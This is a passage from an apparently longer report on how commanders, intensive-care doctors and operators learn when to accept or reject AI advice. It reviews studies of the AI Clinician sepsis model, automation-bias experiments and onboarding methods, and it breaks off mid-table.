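Answers in this task were also much easier to check than a battle plan. Participants could compare the aircraft's wing and tail with a guide. No such guide exists for deciding whether a tank should enter a town, so cadets who did well at this task might still reject a good plan or accept a bad one.

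### Confident people who ignored flawless advice

*Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) describes an earlier study by the Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants played an online game similar to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with others or betray them. An AI offered a suggestion in every round, but players had to open it themselves. One version of the AI always recommended the best choice, while others were designed to make errors. Some versions also gave reasons for their suggestions.

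Two-thirds of players' decisions differed from the AI's suggestion, however many errors it made. Players who thought they knew the game better used the AI less and did significantly worse than those who claimed to know less. Giving them reasons didn't make them agree with the AI more often, and it reduced their awareness of what was happening in the game. James Schaffer, one of the researchers, considered this reduced awareness a sign of complacency. The least competent players were the most likely to say they trusted the AI.

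The two-thirds figure includes players who never opened the advice as well as those who disagreed with it. The players were also members of the public with little at stake, whereas a commander's staff would present the recommendation directly. Still, the result suggests that a more accurate system won't persuade people who think they don't need it. Some players said they trusted the AI but ignored it, which is another reason to measure behaviour instead of stated trust.

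Schaffer suggests that designers could appeal to users' emotions or competitiveness, or make the AI so unobtrusive that people don't notice it. Either approach might increase acceptance, but a commander who doesn't notice the advice can't question it when it is wrong.

### Training proposals for commanders

Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* reports simpler measures that senior American officers proposed in 2019. Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman wanted every piece of machine information to come with a confidence level. Brigadier General David Kumashiro wanted people to ask of the output, "does this make sense?" He also called for continual practice instead of one annual wargame. Frequent practice would help with Simpson's problem of a short record, but a plan like the tank's fails Kumashiro's test at first sight even when it is right. Officers would then need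 to ask a more precise question, such as which fact would make the plan sensible and how they could check it.

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, proposes a broader education. Commanders should learn to define the problem well, since software works within the definition it is given, and then judge whether its answer fits. They should also understand probabilities, know enough about the technology to challenge it, and gain experience in simulated headquarters. Balis and O'Neill want ordinary staff to get this experience as well as enthusiasts.

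They also advise commanders to act when data and intuition agree, and to investigate further when they conflict. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly doubted a computer's report of five American missiles. Sherman, Grant's sceptical subordinate, also followed his experience, but he was wrong. A planner whose intuition conflicts with a strange plan therefore has good reason to investigate it, but not to reject it outright.

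Hill and Blair think teaching commanders to be sceptical is not enough, because careful questioning takes time commanders may not have. They cite a 2024 simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations while they examined the AI's logic. They propose having several independently developed AIs work on the same problem and calling in a human when the answers differ. They compare this with artillery crews, who fire only when separate calculations match.

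However, a battle usually has several reasonable plans, while an artillery calculation has one right answer. If only one system in five finds a brilliant plan, the check will flag a disagreement and pass the plan to a human, who faces Simpson's dilemma again. Agreement can also mislead if the systems learned in the same simulator, as the two teams' fighter agents did.

By playing wargames against the system, officers could lose to plans that looked absurd and learn that such plans can work. They could also learn where the system is weak by finding ways to beat its plans. As with controllers and missile crews, trainers would have to include flawed examples on purpose, because if 97% of the plans were sound, an officer who reviewed 30 would see only about one bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people follow more wrong advice when an aid is consistently accurate.

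*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders are comfortable with AI agents. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an ongoing West Point project to let commanders simulate courses of action during live operations, and derives a training strategy from early experiments. Neither includes a test of whether trained commanders judge plans better than untrained ones.

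MASH came closest to giving operators practice in challenging the system. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes operators acting as "expert evaluators" who looked for faults in the AI's logic and reported them to developers sitting behind them. The developers used this feedback to improve the software, and the quality of the plans rose in the second week. The Air Force has not reported whether the operators also became better at spotting faults. It could find out by testing them on new plans on the first and last days and comparing their results with those of a crew that had not taken part.

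## Intensive care: unusual AI advice for sepsis with no quick proof

The AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London, often recommends different drug doses for patients with sepsis than their doctors gave. If a patient dies, nobody can find out whether the other dose would have saved them, because doctors can't repeat the treatment the way a military headquarters can replay a disputed plan in a wargame.

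### Fluids and vasopressors

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and the organs then get too little blood. Doctors can give fluids through a drip to increase blood volume, or use vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine, to narrow the blood vessels.

According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally given fluids first, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. They add a vasopressor if the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, stays below a target of about 65 mmHg. Patients who need a vasopressor because fluids are not enough have septic shock, and over 40% of them die in hospital.

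Excess fluid collects in the body and strains the organs, while too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors therefore reconsider the doses every few hours, and they disagree widely about the right balance between the two.

### How the AI Clinician learned

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained the system on records from a Boston teaching hospital. It learned in four steps:

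1. **Patient states.** The researchers took 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, in four-hour blocks covering up to 72 hours. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar ones, called states.
2. **Treatments.** Each drug had five levels, none and four ranges of dose, which gave 25 combinations.
3. **Transitions.** The researchers counted how often patients in each state, after each treatment, moved to every other state, left intensive care or died. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
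4. **Rewards.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned the system +100 points, and one who died cost it 100. The program then found the treatment in each state that led to the highest expected score.

The value of giving treatment *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · [*R*(*s*′) + 0.99 · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

*T* is the chance of moving to state *s*′, *R* is any reward received there, and the last term assumes the best available treatment from then on. The factor 0.99 makes a reward count 1% less for each four-hour step of delay. A treatment can therefore score well even if the patient's blood pressure looks worse for a while, provided similar patients who received it survived more often.

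On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second set of records, covering 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive-care units, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the system recommended them 30% of the time. Many of these recommendations would look premature to a doctor who learned to give fluids first.

The AI Clinician's recommendations were unusual but not new, because it could choose only treatments that doctors had already used fairly often in the same patient state. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment. In the other 237, at most 5% had. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which could discover moves that no human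 had tried, the AI Clinician could at most favour a treatment that only a minority of doctors chose.

### Estimating survival under a policy nobody followed

Comparing patients who got the recommended treatment with those who didn't is a misleading test of the advice, because doctors treat sicker patients differently. Suppose doctors had to make one decision for each of 200 patients, whether to start a vasopressor early.

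| Patients | Treatment | Number | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Fluids only | 80 | 76 |
| Mild | Early vasopressor | 20 | 19 |
| Severe | Fluids only | 20 | 10 |
| Severe | Early vasopressor | 80 | 48 |

The vasopressor did as well as fluids alone in mild cases and better in severe ones, where 60% of patients survived compared with 50%. But doctors gave it mainly to severe cases, so it looks harmful overall, with 67 of 100 patients surviving compared with 86 of the 100 who had only fluids.

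Reweighting corrects for this. To estimate survival if everyone had the vasopressor early, a researcher discards the patients who didn't and gives extra weight to those who did. Doctors gave the drug to one in five mild patients, so each of these counts as five people. They gave it to four in five severe patients, so each of these counts as 1.25. The estimate is

(19 × 5 + 48 × 1.25) / 200 = 77.5%,

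slightly better than the 76.5% who actually survived. But if just one more of the 20 mild patients on the vasopressor had died, the estimate would fall to 75%, below the actual figure, which would then be 76%. The conclusion depends on a single patient because doctors rarely gave that treatment in mild cases.

The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors gave the drug to the severe patients who looked worst, and nobody recorded how they looked, reweighting can't correct for that difference between patients.

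Real patients need a series of decisions, so the researcher multiplies the weights:

*w* = product over all steps of [chance that the new policy chooses the treatment given ÷ chance that doctors choose it].

The policy's estimated value is the average of the patients' final scores, weighted by *w*. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, a single disagreement makes *w* zero and removes the patient from the calculation. The next table assumes 13 decisions per patient and the same chance of agreement each time.

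| Doctors agree with the policy at each step | Patients who match at every step | Out of 3,855 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 980 |
| 70% | 1% | 37 |
| 50% | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 |

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this problem with a model similar to the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients' records covered 3.7 four-hour steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate came from a few unusually short stays. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. The more a policy departs from practice, the less evidence there is about it, so the records are least useful for checking its strangest advice.

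For the calculation, Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy so that every patient could count. The softened policy chose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and the others 1% of the time in total. If the 24 other treatments share that 1% equally, each disagreement with the recommendation still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

On this basis, they estimated the AI Clinician's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough way to convert such scores into death rates:

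value ≈ 0.99^*T* × (100 − 200*m*),

where *T* is the number of steps and *m* is the share of patients who die. With 14 steps, about the average in Komorowski and colleagues' data, and the 16.4% hospital mortality in the second set of records, the doctors' value should be about 58, close to the published figure. The AI Clinician's 84.5 would mean a death rate of 1.4%, or nearly 8% if patients recovered so fast that the discount for delay disappeared. Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis over the previous 10–15 years had all failed to reduce mortality. A cut of half or more from adjusting two existing drugs is therefore hard to believe, although the policy could still be somewhat better than usual practice.

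### Criticisms and replies

Komorowski and colleagues' second piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's and rose as the doses moved away from them in either direction. Gottesman's team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, tested this kind of comparison on their similar model and found much the same U-shaped curve for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. The sickest patients get the largest doses and are the most likely to die, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose often just means the patient was very sick.

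The team also found that the advice could depend on arbitrary details of the clustering. They sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new versions recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. A doctor can't tell from one odd recommendation whether it reflects a pattern in the records or the random starting point. Showing how many versions of the model agree would help, though versions trained on the same records can make the same mistake.

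Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to reproduce the results with 5,366 patients and their own model. In most runs, giving no drugs scored better than what doctors did. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues explain that reweighting bases a no-drug policy's score only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They add that the AI Clinician can't benefit from this flaw, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

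This answers the criticism that the AI Clinician amounts to a no-drug policy. But it confirms that the method can give a high score to a policy that would kill patients, and less obvious versions of the same bias could still favour the AI Clinician. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), on another sepsis model, omits such estimates for this reason.

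Jeter and colleagues also showed a patient with very low blood pressure and the doses their model suggested, and argued for correcting blood pressure promptly. Komorowski and colleagues called the case cherry-picked and pointed out that it came from a different model. They defended long-term survival as the goal, citing trials in which better short-term readings did not save lives and were sometimes accompanied by worse survival. They conceded that four-hour steps are coarse. Researchers are still studying which interval to use, for example in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

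Imperial College had announced the study under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (Wighton). The developers' most important concession in the reply was that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### Doctors who accepted part of the advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 24 intensive-care clinicians used a version of the AI Clinician rebuilt from newer records. Each clinician thought aloud while working through four real patient cases from the database. The first case had no AI advice. The second came with a recommendation alone, the third with a recommendation and the measurements that had most influenced it, and the fourth with a recommendation and a ranked list of alternatives. The researchers chose moments when the system disagreed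 with the most common treatment.

Clinicians made the same choice as the AI in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't. Showing the influential measurements made them rate the AI as more useful, but neither kind of explanation made them agree with it more often. From the recordings, the researchers identified four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
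| Ignore | 7 | The advice never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and changed, rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They either followed the whole recommendation or overruled it |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of the advice every time |

One negotiator, for example, agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. The AI Clinician's estimated value applies to its complete policy, not to such compromises, even if they seem sensible. A doctor who accepts its low fluid dose but rejects the accompanying vasopressor has a plan that neither the doctor nor the system would have chosen alone.

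Many objections arose because the advice was unfamiliar. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the standard guidelines, and one said that "we never jump straight to vasopressors", although some evidence supports giving them early. Another compared a recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". That dose looked odd because the developers had set the dose ranges so that each contained a similar number of past treatments, and most four-hour blocks in the records involved little fluid. Telling doctors this in advance would remove one source of strangeness, but the dose could still be wrong.

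Other objections were about missing information. Eleven clinicians wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for instance with ultrasound or by raising the legs, which sends blood back to the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives an example in which the AI recommends more fluid because its records are incomplete, while the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. This doctor has a good reason to overrule the system.

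### How far advice moves a prescription

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment that measured doses directly. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed both drugs for 16 patients on a computer. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with the measurements that had influenced it most.

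| Advice | Average difference in fluid from prescriptions without advice | Average difference in vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
| AI | 90 ml per hour | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| AI with explanation | 85 ml per hour | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

Only the two kinds of AI advice produced statistically significant differences. The explanation had no detectable further effect, and some doctors said the measurements it listed made no physiological sense. Neither doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the advice.

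The experiment shows that advice affects doctors, including those who say they don't find it useful. It can't show whether they prescribed better, because nobody knew the best dose for these patients.

### Dangerous doses defined in advance

Doctors may agree that some treatments are bad even when they can't agree on the best one. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards before comparing the AI Clinician with doctors. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is used here as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

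| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | How often doctors did this in such patients |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 37.4% |

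Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made a hazardous decision 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. The team retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The new version would have made 18,929 of them, 12% fewer than doctors.

The retrained system therefore still recommended thousands of treatments that its developers had classed as dangerous. Like ORION, it can choose a penalised option if the expected benefit is large enough. A separate check could flag every recommendation of a penalised treatment.

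But a flag should prompt a second look, not automatic rejection. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, which suggests some had good reasons. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill in other respects, and acknowledged that some may have been receiving end-of-life care. Some patients with bleeding around the brain also need unusually high blood pressure.

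These limits give doctors a partial standard, like the written limits an engineer can check before switching a power line, but they settle only the extreme cases. For example, advice to start a low dose of vasopressor at a pressure of 62, before the patient has had much fluid, passes all four checks and may still be wrong.

The study gives another reason to distrust values estimated from old records. It scored the original AI Clinician at 99.5, the safer version at 90 and doctors at 0. On the original scale of −100 to +100, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, and 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died.

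### A simulated ward

The same research group then tested whether doctors would stop dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each saw six patients in a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they prescribed both drugs before and after reading a recommendation. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The researchers wrote all the advice themselves, and specialists checked that it was credible.

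Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, so it isn't comparable with the 29%.

Doctors discriminated well, accepting 71% of the right outputs (*h* in the earlier worked example) and 17% of the wrong ones (*f*). But the unsafe doses were extreme by design, and most doctors would have thought them inappropriate, so someone who rejected every dose that looked extreme would have done well. The experiment didn't include advice that looked wrong but was right, so it couldn't test whether doctors would accept such advice.

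Unsafe advice would also be much rarer on a real ward. If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 of the unsafe ones and 284 of the safe ones, so about 94% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. As with the air traffic controllers, many of these rejections might do little harm, but patients would lose any benefit the rejected advice offered.

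After each doctor had decided whether to stop one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried to change their mind with three scripted arguments. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop it changed their minds. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the technology's benefits and limitations, and on the legal position, could have prevented this, but they didn't test one.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these doctors fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. They fixated on each explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too uncertain to interpret with so few doctors. They did not look back at the chart and monitors more after unsafe advice. They seem to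 have recognised that the dose was wrong without investigating why the system had chosen it. That works for an obvious overdose but not for a moderate dose that is only unfamiliar.

Festor and colleagues call the remaining problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system's advice may differ from doctors' advice because it is better on average, yet still be wrong in some cases without any sign of the error.

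### Poor advice that may have helped

In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians who considered a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for routine first steps but more open to it for complex decisions. But Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, suggest that AI may be least reliable in complex cases. Their new model scored better than doctors across 6,928 past patients, but its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. These scores also came from reweighting, so they have the same weaknesses as the AI Clinician's.

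In late 2025 the team gave six complex cases to 228 American critical-care doctors. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each doctor saw one of three kinds of advice, but decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

| What doctors saw | Doctors chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
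| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their lead over doctors without advice could be due to chance.

The doctors didn't achieve this by spotting bad recommendations. They chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good. But how often they chose a neighbouring treatment, for example one level more fluid, varied with the quality of the advice. They seem to have done this more often when the advice was poor, and these adjusted plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation. A few doctors wrote that the AI had made them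 think harder about the patient. The negotiation seen in 2023 may therefore be useful, at least when the advice is close to a good treatment.

"Optimal" here means that the five experts rated the treatment highly. As with the Air Force's battle plans, such ratings can't show whether people recognise something better than the best current practice.

### What training could use

Only trials with patients can show whether following such a system saves lives, but they measure its average effect and cannot show whether a particular dose was right. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluids as retrospective, meaning it comes from past records.

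The studies of doctors described here tested displays and kinds of advice, not training. Festor and colleagues recommend lessons on AI, case studies and hands-on practice. Onboarding, which researchers have explored with pathologists, would also show doctors where a particular system tends to fail.

An exercise that mixes sound and faulty advice would suit doctors as well as controllers and missile crews. The simulated ward already includes both, so trainers would only need to add unusual advice that experts consider defensible, such as an early, low dose of vasopressor. Doctors would first check the dose against the agreed hazards, then look for facts missing from the system's data, such as visible swelling. They would also check how many similar patients had received the treatment, which the version that Sivaraman's team built in 2023 could already show. If the number was small, doctors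 would know that the system's estimate was based on little evidence.

Giving feedback is harder. Trainers could use a panel's ratings, as long as they also told doctors when the panel was divided. The patient's blood pressure an hour or two later would be quicker feedback but could mislead, because the AI Clinician is designed to improve survival at 90 days and sometimes recommends treatment that makes the next reading worse. Doctors who learned from blood pressure alone would learn to reject that advice even when it was right.

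## Experiments that teach people when an AI is right

Nobody can tell a doctor for certain whether an unusual sepsis dose was right, so researchers who test training usually choose tasks with known answers. They can then plant mistakes in an AI's output and tell trainees at once which ones they missed. Some let trainees experience the system's failures during practice, and others teach rules about when to use its answers.

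### Meeting failures in practice

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether operators learn more from experiencing a system's failures than from hearing about them. They had 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, a decision aid raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

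Participants first learned to find faults by hand, then practised with the aid on ten faults. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. It worked perfectly throughout practice for half the participants. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on the faults they had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

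| | Met missed alarms in practice | Had only the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |

The first row corresponds to about 2 people in 11 and 8 in 10. Practice with missed alarms therefore reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission. Seventeen of the 23 participants, split almost evenly between the two groups, followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Participants had checked only about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm earlier diagnoses. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of these readings, while those who followed it had checked 49%.

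The advantage of training disappeared once the other group had experienced a missed alarm at work. But on a real spacecraft the first missed alarm may kill the crew, so there is a good case for having operators experience their first one in a simulator.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice. These trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who were only warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed, which Lee and See call specificity. This is useful because a bad diagnosis shouldn't make an operator stop trusting a good alarm, but it also means that trainers have to include failures of every function that matters.

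A larger experiment found that seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis can reduce errors of commission. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a similar task. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the work session was wrong. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed this wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (5%). Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

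Some of these students worked with the aid for two hours. An early failure by the aid sharply lowered their trust, which recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as trust recovered. They looked at 97% of the relevant readings throughout the session, compared with 92% among students who had seen no early failure. A trainer who relied on trust questionnaires would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

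Even the students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis much less often than participants in the 2008 experiment. The students had passed a test of manual fault-finding beforehand and checked far more of the readings. Skill at the task may therefore protect operators from following wrong advice as much as seeing the aid fail does.

Checking the readings did not always prevent errors. Of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at all the relevant readings. Four had opened every reading but could not correctly report what they had seen. One understood that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

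*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, and suggest that a warning alone offers little protection. But experiencing a failure beforehand made certain errors much less common.

Neither experiment reported how often participants rejected correct diagnoses. In this task, more checking should reduce both kinds of error, because the readings show whether the aid is right. When operators cannot check the output, seeing failures may only make them more suspicious, as happened in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments.

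Professional experience does not replace this kind of training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. Failure training would have shown the radiologists some of the AI's mistakes, but the first ten suggestions showed them only correct answers. Researchers could repeat the experiment with one or two wrong suggestions among the first ten, followed by feedback, to test whether radiologists then catch more of the later errors without rejecting more correct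 suggestions.

### Finding the cases in which to use the AI

An operator who can't check an output still has to decide whether to use it, and it helps to know in which kinds of case the AI does better than people. Researchers at MIT developed a form of onboarding, or training before use, that finds these cases in past data and turns them into lessons. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated most of the work:

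1. **Record what people do.** People do the task alone and then with the AI, without training. This shows where they make mistakes and when they tend to use the AI's answer.
2. **Map the cases.** A program turns each case, together with the AI's answer, into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together.
3. **Find a region.** The program looks for a group of neighbouring cases in which one rule, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it", would prevent the most errors. It then repeats the search to add more regions.
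4. **Describe the region.** A language model reads 15 cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a short description. The program finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model uses them to write a better one.
5. **Teach the rule.** The trainee judges a case with the AI's answer on the screen and learns whether each of them was right. The trainee then sees the region's description, its rule, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI are there. After the last lesson, the trainee repeats the ones they got wrong.

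In step 3, a case with numbers *z* belongs to the region if

√( Σ *w*(*j*)² · (*z*(*j*) − *c*(*j*))² ) < *γ*,

where *c* is the region's centre, *γ* is its radius, and the weights *w* determine how much each number counts. The program chooses all three, along with the rule, to maximise

gain = Σ [ error under the person's habit − error under the rule ],

where the sum runs over the cases in the region and an error counts as 1. It also penalises regions that are too small or too large, and can require that the same choice be best for most cases in a region.

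Step 4 prevents descriptions that are true but too broad. In one example, the region consisted of night-time photographs of highways without cars. The first description mentioned highways at night but not the absence of cars, because the captions listed only what was present. After the program supplied a busy city street as a counterexample, the language model added that there were no cars.

### An invented region

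Suppose an AI looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs. The program finds a region of 100 photographs of wet streets at night, in which the AI is right 85 times and people working alone are right 60 times. Before training, people use the AI's answer 30% of the time, whether or not it is right, so they get 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 60 = 67.5 right. If they always used the AI's answer, they would get 85 right, so the rule has a gain of 17.5. The table adds a second region in which the AI is worse than people. For simplicity, neither region has to meet the requirement that the same choice be best in most cases.

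| | Wet streets at night | Distant lights by day |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 85 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Person alone right | 60 | 80 |
| Right with the usual habit | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| Rule | Use the AI's answer | Ignore the AI's answer |
| Right when following the rule | 85 | 80 |

The two rules together raise the number of correct results from 140 to 165 out of 200. Before training, the person accepted 30% of the AI's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Afterwards they accept 85 of its 140 correct answers (*h* = 61%) and 15 of its 60 wrong ones (*f* = 25%), so both wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance fall.

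The person still can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one within a region. They now accept all 15 of the AI's mistakes on wet streets at night, whereas with their old habit they would have rejected about ten of them. An operator who can check individual outputs in such a region should keep doing so.

The method could in principle help people recognise correct but unfamiliar outputs. The AI's answer helps define each region, so the program could find, for example, a type of recommendation that experts usually reject although it is usually right. But the method needs many past cases with known answers, which sepsis doctors and military planners don't have.

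The method also requires information about where its trainees make mistakes. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested an earlier version on simulated learners. In one test, 30 lessons brought a learner within 6.4 percentage points of the best possible accuracy when the method had full information about the learner's abilities and habits. Without information about the learner's abilities, the gap was 13.5 points, not much better than the 16.7 points with no lessons.

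### Half the trainees learned the right lesson

Mozannar and colleagues then tried the earlier version on 150 people recruited online. Participants answered questions about passages from Wikipedia and could let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. The first group worked through nine examples, with feedback and similar cases for comparison. They wrote down a rule after each example and could see their rules during the test. The second group studied examples that a different method had selected. Neither of these groups could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The third group had no training but could see the answer.

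The overall score measures how closely the words of an answer match the words of the correct answer. The AI was right on 7 of each person's 15 test questions, so readers can also estimate from the published averages how often people used its right and wrong answers.

| | Onboarding | Other examples | No training, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Used the AI when it was right (estimate) | 60% | 47% | 61% |
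| Used the AI when it was wrong (estimate) | 51% | 44% | 39% |

After onboarding, people who couldn't see the AI's answers used correct ones about as often as untrained people who could see them. But the trained group also used more wrong answers. The experiment didn't include untrained people who couldn't see the answers, so it can't show how much the training improved on guessing.

Only 25 of the 50 people in the onboarding group wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI was good at a particular topic. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the others. The accurate rules may have helped, but people who write them may also be more careful readers. Those 25 people still used the AI for about 47% of the questions it got wrong. Mozannar told Engineers Ireland that people who had learned accurate lessons did not always follow their own rules. Similarly, some of the grandmasters who studied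 AlphaZero's ideas mentioned its move and then played another.

### Better results with photographs than with questions

The 2023 version gave trainees the descriptions instead of asking them to write their own. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on two tasks with real AI models. In the first, groups of 50 people judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. In the second, people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old.

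| Accuracy | Road photographs | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
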